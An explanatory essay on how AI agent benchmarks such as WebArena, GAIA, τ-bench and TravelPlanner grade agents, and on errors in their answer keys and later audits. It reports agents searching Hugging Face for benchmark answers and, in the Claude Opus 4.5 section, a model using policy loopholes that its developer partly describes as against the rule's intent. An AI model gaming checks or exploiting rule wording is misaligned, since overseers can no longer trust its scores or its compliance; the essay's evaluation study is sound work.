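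Computer science students failed more than a fifth of tasks that take two minutes. Half of their 37 failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the work unfinished. For example, one student gave a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time, and another gave a name but no email address. In the other half, the students were further from what the task required.

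These examples don't show that the tasks are unclear. "Name and email" is a clear request, and a student in a hurry overlooked half of it. If careful reading had prevented all the failures of this kind, the students would have reached about 89 percent. The human baseline is therefore not an upper limit, and an agent that scores above it may just be more careful than the students were.

Other tasks really are unclear. ServiceNow's documentation discusses one that asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 kilometres of Niagara Falls by road. Agents disagreed about what a full address includes, and one replied with a street, a town, a county, a state, a postcode and a country. Even a careful reader can't tell which of these an answer must include to pass. The paper doesn't report how often the first two annotators disagreed about the golden answer, which would be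 a more direct measure of clarity.

### Scores from 2023 to late 2026

In 2023, the best agent, GPT-4 without the hint, did about one task in seven. Steel.dev keeps a leaderboard of results that developers and researchers have reported since then. These entries, as of late November 2026, show the rise:

| Reported | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | SteP | 33.5% |
| August 2024 | Jace AWA-1.5 | 57.1% |
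| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | IBM CUGA | 61.7% |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | 68.0% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | 74.3% |

The systems differ in their models, tools and computing budgets, so the table doesn't isolate progress in language models. The top figure, for WebTactix, leaves out 13 tasks. WebTactix passed 594 tasks, or 73.2 percent of all 812.

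The highest documented score on the full benchmark is 75.7 percent, from *cotomi Act* (2026), which describes a browser agent that learns office work by watching people. The researchers found that WebArena's grader accepted some failures and rejected some successes, affecting a noticeable share of tasks, so three annotators checked every verdict by hand. The researchers also told the agent what format to use for answers. On the 179 tasks they identify as those used in the human study, the agent scored 80.4 percent, just above the students' 78.2 percent.

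I would not put much weight on that lead, except that it shows agents and students at about the same level.

With fewer than 200 tasks, either figure can vary by about six points by chance. The students' instructions also did not include the format notes.

Progress on the original benchmark has slowed, and the remaining failures are unevenly spread across sites. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) reports 71.2 percent overall, with 87.4 percent on the forum and only 55.9 percent on the map. Map tasks may be harder for agents, but their answers also tend to be addresses, distances and times, which people write in many ways, so some of the gap could come from the grader. Even an agent that did every task would lose points to false fails, and later audits have measured how many there are. *WebArena Verified* is a revision of all 812 tasks intended to repair the checks.

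Developers of the newest models mostly report results on other benchmarks. The latest entries on Steel.dev's leaderboard, from October 2026, are two versions of a mid-sized NVIDIA model that scored about 50 percent. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a successor with a wider range of sites, including design, analytics and travel, tested stronger models. With a limit of 50 steps, GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each working through its developer's coding agent, both reached 62.3 percent. Because the tasks are different, this is not a decline from the 75.7 percent reached on the original WebArena.

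## 2023: GAIA and the single short answer

WebArena's graders inspect the internal state of websites, so Zhou and colleagues had to run their own copies of the sites. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023) uses the live web and checks only the agent's final answer. It contains 466 questions for general-purpose AI assistants, some with an attached file such as a spreadsheet or a photograph. An agent may use any tools and take any number of steps, but its answer must be a number, a few words or a short list.

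One of the hardest questions starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller. The agent has to identify the smaller one, find out which NASA astronaut group that person belonged to, and look up how long each member spent in space. It must then leave out anyone who never went to space and convert the shortest total into minutes. A program can instantly check the agent's response against the golden answer, "White; 5876", which a person may need a quarter of an hour to find.

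### Hard to do, easy to check

Mialon and colleagues compare their tasks to proof of work, a technique in which a computer solves a laborious problem whose solution is easy to verify. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1993 as a defence against junk mail. The sender's computer would have to do a trivial amount of work for each email, which would add up to a lot for someone sending a million.

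In such a scheme, the puzzle for each email depends on that email, so its solution is no use for the next. GAIA's questions stay the same, and anyone who has seen the answer "White; 5876" can submit it without researching any astronauts. A right answer shows that the agent did the work only if it could not have guessed, remembered or looked up the answer.

Guessing is hopeless for most questions, since nobody hits on 5,876 minutes by luck. It's less hopeless for puzzles. One question describes a Rubik's cube that has come apart into small cubes, with one piece missing, and the agent must name the missing piece's two colours. A cube has only 12 pieces with two colours. The question also mentions that all the blue pieces have turned up, which leaves eight, so an agent that ignores the rest of the puzzle is right one time in eight. (GPT-4 worked through the clues at length and got it wrong.)

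Answers that draw on memory are harder to judge. GPT-4 without any tools passed 9.1 percent of the easiest questions, including some for which the human annotators had browsed the web. Mialon and colleagues found that it mostly knew the intermediate facts and combined them. They accept this as fair because an assistant that knows a fact doesn't need to search for it, but the same would not apply to a memorised final answer.

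The researchers typed the questions into a search engine to see how many they could answer from the first page of results. They could answer 7.4 percent of the easiest questions and none of the others. They had told the question writers to make sure the answers weren't online in plain text, but at least one question comes close to breaking this rule. It asks for the city where certain Vietnamese moth specimens ended up. GPT-4's first search returned a catalogue whose title includes the words "deposited in the Zoological Institute, St. Petersburg", so the agent only had to expand "St." to "Saint".

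### What the scoring function accepts

Each agent receives the same instructions about format. It must end its response with the words "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a number, a phrase of as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas or units, and text should have no articles or abbreviations, unless the question specifies otherwise.

The scoring function, which Hugging Face hosts with the leaderboard, is a short Python program. It chooses a method of comparison by looking at the golden answer:

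1. If the golden answer is a number, the program deletes any dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and converts the rest to a number. The two must be exactly equal. An answer that the program can't convert fails.
2. If the golden answer contains a comma or semicolon, the program treats it as a list. It splits both answers at every comma and semicolon, and fails the agent if the lists differ in length. It then compares the items in order, numbers as numbers and text as text, ignoring spaces and capital letters.
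3. Any other golden answer is plain text. The program removes all spaces, punctuation and capital letters from both answers, and what remains must be identical.

One GAIA question comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and has the golden answer 89706.00. If an agent answers "$89,706.00", the scoring program removes the dollar sign and comma, converts the rest to the number 89706, and marks the answer correct. "89706 dollars" fails because the program can't convert text containing the word "dollars" to a number. The program doesn't allow for rounding, so the questions have to state the required precision.

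The golden answer to the question about the specimens is "Saint Petersburg", which becomes "saintpetersburg". An agent that answers "saint petersburg." passes. "St. Petersburg" becomes "stpetersburg" and fails, which is strict but fair, since the question asks for a name without abbreviations. "Saint Petersburg, Russia" also fails, because the golden answer contains no comma, so the program uses the method for plain text and the extra word remains.

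The astronaut question goes wrong. Its last sentence reads "Use commas as thousands separators in the number of minutes." Here is what the program does with four possible answers:

| Agent's answer | Items after splitting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White; 5876 | White / 5876 | pass |
| White, 5876 | White / 5876 | pass |
| White; 5,876 | White / 5 / 876 | fail |
| 5876; White | 5876 / White | fail |

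The third answer is the one the question asks for, but the program rejects it. The program splits the answer at the thousands separator, which gives three items where the golden answer has two, so it never compares them. An agent that overlooks the instruction and leaves out the comma passes. If the golden answer included the comma, it would also be split into three items, and "White; 5876" would fail instead. Splitting only at semicolons whenever the golden answer contains one would fix the problem.

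Ignoring spaces can also produce a false pass. The program removes them so that "sea gull" matches "seagull", according to a comment in the code. But one validation question gives the agent a run of letters and asks for the sentence hidden in it, "The seagull glided peacefully to my chair." In *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, Hugging Face user amedhat pointed out that an agent can pass by copying the letters from the question without solving it. A member of the GAIA team first replied that this wasn't an issue for their dataset, then conceded that they had missed this question when they designed the function.

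Errors of this second kind should be rare because GAIA's program compares the whole answer, so an agent can't hedge by listing candidates, as it could under WebArena's must_include check. However, comparing the whole answer also fails more correct answers over their format. A fixed program is also consistent, which an LLM judge may not be. When *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), an analysis of a commercial agent, reapplied the official function to 218 already graded attempts, every verdict stayed the same.

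### One answer per question

Exact comparison works only if a question has a single right answer, and most of the effort in building GAIA went into ensuring this. The researchers wrote a first set of questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators, who wrote more. The annotators had to use sources likely to stay online and to name the source in any question that would be ambiguous without it.

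One question shows a photographed pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". Later edits to the article don't change the answer, but the agent has to find the old version. The astronaut question likewise specifies "As of August 2023".

Two more annotators then answered each question independently. A question counted as valid if both gave the question writer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Of 623 drafted questions, 68 percent were valid as written, and the team corrected or removed the rest. At most 466 of the 623 can have reached the finished benchmark, so the team must have dropped at least 157. This suggests that it removed more questions than it corrected, although Mialon and colleagues describe most disagreements as needing only a simple fix. They estimate that each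 question took about two hours of annotators' time in total.

The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions usually need at most one tool and five steps, Level 2 questions several tools and five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions any number of tools and steps. These limits are loose, and one Level 1 question, about enrolment in a clinical trial, took its author eight steps.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
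|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in GAIA | 146 | 245 | 75 | 466 |
| Drafts valid as written | 75% | 68% | 47% | 68% |
| People's success rate | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |
| People's average time in minutes | 6.8 | 10.5 | 17.7 | |
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% |

Harder questions were also harder to make unambiguous. More than half of the Level 3 drafts had a defect that their authors hadn't noticed.

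The human score comes from the same two annotators who validated each question, and it counts only valid questions. A valid question is one that at least one of the two answered correctly, so a question that both got wrong would be discarded as defective. This inflates the human score. If every annotator had the same independent chance of answering each question correctly, a measured 92 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 91 percent. The gap would be larger if some good questions were hard for everybody.

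GPT-4 also had some help in reaching 15 percent. The researchers hand-picked the plugins (add-ons for searching, reading files or running code) that seemed most useful for each question. Even so, the 77-point gap impressed people in 2023, when language models were already beating most humans on professional exams.

### What the format leaves out

Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA does not grade how an agent reaches its answer, because several routes can lead to the right answer and the team saw no simple way to grade them. An agent can therefore pass despite a mistake along the way. For example, an agent that mistakes the smaller astronaut for a colleague from the same NASA group will look up the same list of people and still arrive at "White; 5876".

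Many questions also read unnaturally because they include details about dates, rounding and separators that the grader needs but no user would write. A real user would ask something vaguer, and a good assistant would choose the most trustworthy source or cite several. Mialon and colleagues left this out because it is difficult to grade factually, so GAIA doesn't test whether an agent can work out what an unclear request means. It also doesn't test whether an agent can write a long research report, because no short golden answer can represent one.

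GAIA's tasks also never require the agent to change anything. The agent may browse websites, but it never has to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting, because hundreds of test runs would fill real sites with spam. Its successor, Gaia2, tests such actions in simulated apps.

Mialon and colleagues thought their questions were fairly robust, but they expected some evidence to disappear as the web changed and some answers to leak into training data. They wrote that "static benchmarks are broken benchmarks in the making" and suggested removing broken questions every year.

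### From 15 to 93 percent

Mialon and colleagues published the answers to about a third of the questions, the validation set, so developers could test their agents. They kept the other 300 or so answers secret for an official leaderboard. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

On the validation set, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.9 percent, the best result from 2025 on *GAIA Benchmark*, a results page run by researchers at Princeton. Developers reported higher scores for their own systems: about 67 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research, 73 for Manus and 75 for Genspark. MiroMind's *GAIA Validation* lists a score of 73.9 percent. By 2026, the most accurate of 15 agents on a second Princeton page, *Benchmark*, had reached 79.2 percent.

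Scores on the secret questions are even higher. The top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* in July 2026, which CustomGPT.ai submitted in June, scored 93.4 percent. It combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Steel.dev notes that the leading entries generally combine models, so their scores can't be credited to any one model.

The CustomGPT.ai system scored slightly above the human 92 percent overall. Its lead comes entirely from Level 1, the easiest questions, where it scored 97.9 percent and people scored 93.9. On Levels 2 and 3 it scored 91.8 and 87.8 percent, within half a point of people on both. The top entry is about 20 questions short of a perfect score. With about 300 questions in the test, chance alone can move a score by three points either way, so GAIA can no longer rank the best systems against one another or against people.

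### Answers that anyone can find

The safeguards against leaked answers have mostly failed for the validation set. *H2O.ai Tops the General AI Assistant Test*, a 2025 company announcement, acknowledges that all the validation questions and answers are widely available online. Some of the copies come from good scientific practice, as when MiroMind published the full record of its agent's work on all 165 validation questions. The record lets others check how the agent reached its answers, but it also puts another set of correct answers online. Hugging Face has since closed the validation leaderboard as "no longer informative".

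An agent with a search tool may also find the answers without having seen them in training. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, examined records of agents working on four other benchmarks and found that some searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. In the analysis of the commercial agent, its developers checked for this on GAIA by searching every stored trajectory for the addresses of pages known to contain the answers. This is a sensible precaution, but it cannot detect answers the model remembers from training.

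Mialon and colleagues counted on being able to read an agent's reasoning to tell real work from memory, but on the official leaderboard the reasoning is optional and only the answers are required. Keeping the answers secret protects the official set much better, but each submission still returns a score, and a developer can keep whichever changes raised it. The June entry is labelled "v22", so some of its 93.4 percent may come from this kind of selection.

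### Errors in the answer key

During 2025, several users opened threads on the dataset's Hugging Face page disputing the golden answers to at least four validation questions. *OWL* (2025), which introduces a system of cooperating agents, attributed 9.6 percent of that system's failures on GAIA to a related problem, ambiguous language or questions.

A systematic check followed in July 2026. *GAIA-Verified* (2026), a corrected copy of the validation set on Hugging Face, lists 27 of the 165 questions (16.4 percent) as defective. It corrects the golden answers to nine of them and removes the other 18, which could not be fixed without rewriting the question.

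Most of the defects come from changes on the web or from the wording of the questions. Databases have recalculated their figures and pages have vanished, so some answers that were right in 2023 no longer are. Other questions, read literally, have a different answer from the one their author intended. Plain mistakes by annotators are a minority. In two cases the golden answer includes an article such as "the", which the format instructions forbid and the scoring function doesn't remove, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

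An agent that found the true answer to every validation question would be marked wrong on most of those 27 and score about 84 percent. The 79.2 percent on Princeton's page is therefore only about 5 points below the score of such an agent, and a score far above 84 percent would suggest that the agent had learned the answer key.

The best system scores 93.4 percent on the secret questions. This is puzzling because they came from the same process and are just as old, so they should have a similar ceiling. The secret questions may have fewer defects, or systems may often reach the golden answer even on questions that the audit calls defective. A more worrying possibility is that repeated submissions have fitted the top systems to the answer key, including its errors. An audit of the secret set would settle how much each of these contributes, but only the GAIA team can do one.

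### What a score still tells a reader

A low score is still informative, because an agent that fails most validation questions when the answers are all over the web clearly has a problem. The problem may not be its model, though. On Princeton's first results page, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a high reasoning setting scored 64.2 percent in one scaffold and 35.8 percent in another, with the same questions and scoring rule. That gap is larger than the gap between most pairs of models on the page when they use the same scaffold.

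A single run also doesn't show which questions an agent passes reliably. Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to be robust to randomness in the text that models generate, since only the final answer counts. This holds for the wording of an answer but not for whether the agent finds it. The commercial agent passed 44, 43, 43 and 43 of the 53 Level 1 validation questions in four complete runs, but even between the two most similar runs, five questions changed from pass to fail or the reverse. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat each question as having its own pass rate and repeat the questions whose rates are still uncertain. On GAIA and one other agent benchmark, this took over 40 percent fewer runs than repeating every question equally often.

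An agent's answers are also easier to rely on if it is less confident when it is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. An agent whose confidence carries no information scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The agent with 79.2 percent on GAIA scores 0.57, so its stated confidence gives a user hardly any help in identifying the fifth or so of its answers that are wrong according to the answer key.

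## 2024: Travel and customer-service tasks, checked by database state or by constraints

GAIA's questions never require an agent to change anything, but many jobs people want to delegate do, such as booking a trip. Trip bookings are awkward to grade because many different ones can satisfy the same request. Suppose a user asks for a weekend in Lisbon in May, flying from Manchester, for under £500. If six outbound flights, five return flights and ten hotels fit the request in any combination, there are 300 acceptable bookings, and a grader with a single golden outcome would reject 299 of them.

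Fares change and seats sell out, so the golden booking may not exist a week later. Users also have preferences they don't mention, and may not realize they dislike 6 a.m. departures until an agent books one. An airline's agent can also do exactly what the customer wants and still be wrong, for example by refunding a non-refundable ticket against the airline's rules.

Two 2024 benchmarks, τ-bench and TravelPlanner, handle changing prices as WebArena did, by giving the agent a fixed copy of the data. τ-bench specifies each task in enough detail that only one outcome is acceptable, while TravelPlanner accepts any plan that meets a list of constraints.

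### τ-bench: one permitted outcome

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench (short for "tool-agent-user") in June 2024. The agent works for an online shop in 115 tasks and for an airline in 50. It has tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer. Only the simulated customer sees the task's instruction, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants through conversation.

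When the conversation ends, a program computes the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the golden one, and 0 otherwise. The program produces the golden database by running a stored series of actions on a fresh copy of the starting data. The agent can reach the same result through different actions and can look up any number of records. The factor r_output is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain every string on a stored list, and 0 otherwise.

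In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The task's JSON file contains these grading fields:

```
"actions": [
  {"name": "return_delivered_order_items",
   "arguments": {
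     "order_id": "#W2890441",
     "item_ids": ["2366567022"],
     "payment_method_id": "credit_card_1061405"}}
],
"outputs": ["54.04", "41.64"]
```

All three products came in one order, and the shop's policy allows a return or an exchange on a delivered order, but not both. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and exchanging the other two items saves $41.64. The golden outcome is therefore a return of item 2366567022, the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card. Here are four ways an attempt could go:

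| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes both amounts, gets her consent, returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but quotes only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotes both amounts but exchanges the bed and chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes both amounts, returns the bottle without asking her | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent in the last row breaks the policy, which requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any such change. When Sierra's researchers introduced the benchmark, they wrote that r = 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for success, and gave the missing confirmation as their example.

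The text check is as crude as WebArena's must_include. An agent that tells Davis she will save "about $54" fails the check, but one that mistakenly says $154.04 passes it because the message contains the required "54.04".

To make sure each task had only one outcome, the researchers drafted an instruction, ran an agent on it and read the conversation. Wherever the simulated customer could reasonably have chosen differently, they made the instruction more specific and tried again. Without Davis's rule about saving the most money, for example, she might choose the exchange in some runs, and the grader would fail an agent for doing as she asked.

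GAIA puts the details its grader needs in the question, while τ-bench gives them to a simulated customer, who reveals them in conversation. This makes the task more realistic for the agent, though a customer who accepts only one outcome is still unusual.

The method also depends on the researchers working out that outcome correctly. An agent that does nothing passes tasks where the right response is to refuse, and such an agent scored 38 percent on the airline section in Zhu and colleagues' audit.

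### pass^k: succeeding every time

A company that handles the same request hundreds of times a day needs an agent that gets it right every time. τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task.

Suppose an agent has attempted a task n times and succeeded c times. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of those attempts, where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k that can be drawn from n. Of these groups, C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimate for the task is therefore

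pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark averages it over all tasks. With 6 successes in 8 attempts and k = 4, there are 70 possible groups, and 15 of them contain no failure. So pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21, although the agent's average success rate is 0.75.

Counting groups avoids the bias that comes from raising the measured rate to the fourth power, which would give 0.32 for a rate of 0.75. That method gives too high an estimate on average, because the fourth power rises more when good luck pushes the measured rate above the true one than it falls after an equal amount of bad luck.

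Many benchmarks instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The example has only two failures, so any four attempts include a success and pass@4 is 1. The same eight attempts therefore score 1.00, 0.75 or 0.21, depending on the measure.

The leaderboard in Sierra's *tau-bench* repository, which holds the code for the benchmark's first version, shows how quickly scores fall when a model must succeed repeatedly. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 69.2 percent of single attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^4, the chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a task, was 46.2 percent. On airline tasks, the score fell from 46.0 to 22.5 percent. If the model had had the same 69.2 percent chance on every retail task, its pass^4 would have been only 23 percent. The higher actual figure means that the model completed some tasks almost every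 time and others almost never.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) presents UI-TAU Bench, a relative of τ-bench that uses the more lenient measure. The agent writes a small form for the user to fill in instead of asking questions one by one. The benchmark tests unstated preferences by starting from a complete database change, removing two to five details besides internal identifiers, and leaving them out of the request. The agent must recover the missing details from the database or the user, and the final database must match the reference exactly.

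On 300 of these tasks, a small trained model scored 58.0 percent on pass@3, against 46.7 percent for Claude Opus 5. Pass@3 suits situations where someone can discard a bad attempt and start again, but pass^3 would be more relevant when a bad attempt affects a customer directly, such as by mistakenly cancelling their flight.

### TravelPlanner: any plan that meets the constraints

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks constraints rather than database state. It has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days within the United States. The agent searches a fixed collection of about four million records and writes a day-by-day plan with transport, meals, attractions and accommodation, but doesn't book anything. A language model converts the plan into a structured format, and scripts check it against hard constraints from the user's request and commonsense constraints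 that apply to every trip.

| Constraint | Kind | What the script requires |
|---|---|---|
| Within the database | commonsense | Every flight, hotel, restaurant and attraction exists in the records |
| Complete information | commonsense | The plan has no major gaps, such as a night without accommodation |
| Current city | commonsense | Each day's activities are in that day's city |
| City route | commonsense | The cities come in a sensible order and the trip ends at home |
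| Restaurants | commonsense | No restaurant appears twice |
| Attractions | commonsense | No attraction appears twice |
| Transport | commonsense | The means of travel don't conflict, as flying out and driving one's own car back would |
| Minimum stay | commonsense | The stay is as long as the accommodation requires |
| Budget | hard | The total cost is within the limit |
| Room rule | hard | The accommodation allows what the user needs, such as pets |
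| Room type | hard | The user gets, for example, an entire home |
| Cuisine | hard | Each requested cuisine appears in the plan |
| Transport preference | hard | The plan respects requests such as "no flights" |

Many of the checks are simple lookups, but the budget check requires arithmetic. Suppose two people have $1,400 for a three-day trip. Their flights cost $150 out and $170 back per person, or $640 in total. Two nights in a $180 room add $360, and six meals at an average of $25 per person add $300. The total is $1,300, so the plan passes. If a third person joins and the room sleeps two, the script counts two rooms, and the total rises to $2,130.

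The scripts check the hard constraints only if the plan is complete and everything in it exists in the database. If a plan includes an invented hotel, for example, the scripts have no price for it and can't calculate the total cost.

A plan succeeds if it passes all the applicable checks. In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on six of the 1,000 test requests, or 0.6 percent. When Xie and colleagues gave it all the relevant records so that it didn't need to search, it succeeded on 4.4 percent. In that setting, its plans met 80.6 percent of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 15.2 percent of the plans met all eight. That is close to the 18 percent expected if a plan had an independent 80.6 percent chance of meeting each constraint.

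These results are a poor guide to current systems. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached 93.9 percent with a constraint solver in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*. A language model translates the request into formulas, much like the goals in automated planning. The solver then finds values that satisfy all of them, or proves that none exist. Without a solver, OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 10 percent when given all the information.

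Google DeepMind's *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro could solve more than 98 percent of the problems in TravelPlanner and a similar benchmark without a solver. The model wrote many candidate plans, a program identified the constraints each plan violated, and the model combined and revised the best ones.

Both methods need the constraints in a form that a program can check. It is fair to supply them, since a human travel agent also knows that a trip should end at home. But a score of 94 percent then measures how well a system satisfies a known list of constraints, not whether it can work out which constraints apply to a particular traveller.

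TravelPlanner's scripts don't check the time of day, so a plan can include dinner in Denver on an evening when the flight lands at 11 p.m. Museum tickets don't count towards the budget. The scripts also don't check how far the restaurant is from the hotel, or whether a family with a toddler would enjoy the trip.

The constraints can also be too strict. The restaurant check rejects a plan with breakfast at the same café every morning, even though some travellers would be happy with it. Adding constraints would catch more bad plans, but each one is also a guess about what travellers want.

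### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

τ-bench's single outcomes also contain guesses, and in November 2025 one of them became the subject of a public dispute. It concerned the airline tasks of τ²-bench, which Sierra had released in June 2025. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights. A distressed customer asks for one anyway, and the benchmark expects the agent to refuse.

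Claude Opus 4.5 found a way to help the customer, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* includes part of its reasoning. The policy lets all passengers, including those in basic economy, change cabin class without changing flights, and it lets passengers in other classes change their flights. The model therefore planned to upgrade the customer first and then move the flights by two days. It noted that this would cost more money but was within the policy. The grader marked the attempt as a failure because the final database differed from the golden one.

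In that announcement, Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" but acknowledged that in other settings, clever ways around a restriction could count as reward hacking, which means exploiting the wording of a rule or objective. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report on the same model, describes the upgrade more critically, as a loophole that conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. It also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one for the desired dates, on the grounds that this was not a "modification".

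Whether the grader was wrong depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the text the agent received, the upgrade was allowed and the result is a false fail. If it is what the airline meant, the agent undermined a rule it was supposed to enforce, and the grader was right. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, similarly asks to whom the model was "aligned", given that the agent was working for the airline but left the customer better off.

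The case for a false fail seems stronger. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. So it followed the rule once the rule was clear, and the original text was not clear. In τ-bench's own introductory example, the agent refuses to change a basic economy flight and proposes cancelling and rebooking instead, so it is hard to call that route an obvious violation.

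Anthropic also produced a corrected version of the airline section. The corrections cover the loopholes and several other problems with task setup and grading, so the difference between the columns is not due to the loopholes alone:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

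Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied on the original tasks but are 10 points apart on the corrected ones. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it corrected a test of its own models, but it submitted its changes to the benchmark's maintainers and advised against using the original airline section to compare models.

### Correcting the golden outcomes

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an audit by researchers at Amazon published that same month, supports the view that the airline tasks had a ceiling near 70 percent. The researchers reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand and estimated that errors limited scores to about 70 percent in the airline section and 92 percent in retail. These limits correspond to errors in roughly 15 of the 50 airline tasks and 9 of the 115 retail tasks. The researchers also noted that τ²-bench had kept both sections unchanged.

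Some of the golden outcomes broke the benchmark's own policies. In one retail task, the stored solution exchanged a product for an identical one, although the policy only allows exchanges for a different option. In an airline task, the stored solution issued a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and the customer wanted neither. An agent that followed the policy would have failed both tasks, so r = 1 was not even necessary for success on them.

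Other tasks turned out to have more than one acceptable outcome. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the airline instructions and 53 of the retail ones lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the grader accepts only one. Asking which card to use doesn't help the agent, because the instruction doesn't specify one, so its result depends partly on luck.

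They corrected the errors, added the missing details and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The same three models did better on it, by very different amounts:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, Verified | Retail, original | Retail, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

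GPT-5 moved from last place to first in the airline section after the revision fixed wrong golden outcomes and vague instructions. These errors had affected some agents more than others, so they changed the ranking as well as shrinking the gaps between agents. The table doesn't show which of the two problems lowered GPT-5's score more, because the revision fixed both at once.

Researchers at Princeton removed the defective tasks. Their results page for the original airline section, *Benchmark*, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known defects. A separate page, also called *Benchmark*, reports results on the other 26, where the best agent scores 83.1 percent. Removing a defective task avoids the new mistakes that rewriting it could introduce, but it leaves so few tasks that each counts for almost 4 percentage points of the score.

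On 18 March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which includes more than 75 fixes according to the current code repository, *tau2-bench*. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, credits Amazon's audit and several contributions from Anthropic. The fixes remove wrong expected actions, clarify instructions, correct impossible constraints and add missing fallbacks, which tell the simulated customer what to do if their first request can't be met (Mei Davis already had one). A score on "τ-bench airline" is now hard to interpret without knowing which version of the tasks was used.

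In the telecom section, added with τ²-bench, the agent has to guide a customer through fixing a technical problem. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks maintained by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes its grader as requiring both the correct tool calls and the desired end state. That is stricter than τ-bench's original rule, but GPT-5 scored 93.9 percent on the telecom tasks, against 58.0 percent on the uncorrected airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.2 percent on telecom, which leaves little room to compare newer models.

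τ³-bench added a banking section, where agents have more room to improve. The banking policies are spread over 698 documents, and the agent must find the rules that apply before it changes anything. Sierra again grades the final database. At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks. Even when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, it reached only 40 percent, so finding them was not the only difficulty.

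### Scoring compliance with the policy

None of these corrections solves the problem in the last row of the Mei Davis table, where the agent returned the bottle without asking. The database is the same whether or not the customer agreed, so a grader has to read the conversation to detect a missing confirmation.

Skipping the confirmation also leads to wrong end states. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard that describes each planned database change to the simulated customer and waits for a reply, so the customer can object to a wrong booking before the agent makes it. Together with a method for shortening the conversation history, it raised Qwen3-Thinking's score on the corrected airline tasks from 58.0 to 68.7 percent.

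They also found that success depended heavily on whether an agent made the same number of database changes as a successful reference attempt. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96 percent, while a difference of one lookup cut them by only 19 percent. This is partly due to the grader's design, since an extra cancellation changes the database and an extra lookup does not, even if the agent should not have read that customer's record.

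Princeton's researchers score compliance separately from success. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives each agent a compliance score between 0 and 1 for the 26 airline tasks, alongside its accuracy:

| Accuracy | Compliance |
|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.98 |
| 78.5% | 0.99 |
| 73.8% | 0.88 |
| 72.3% | 0.86 |
| 59.2% | 0.92 |
| 44.6% | 0.78 |

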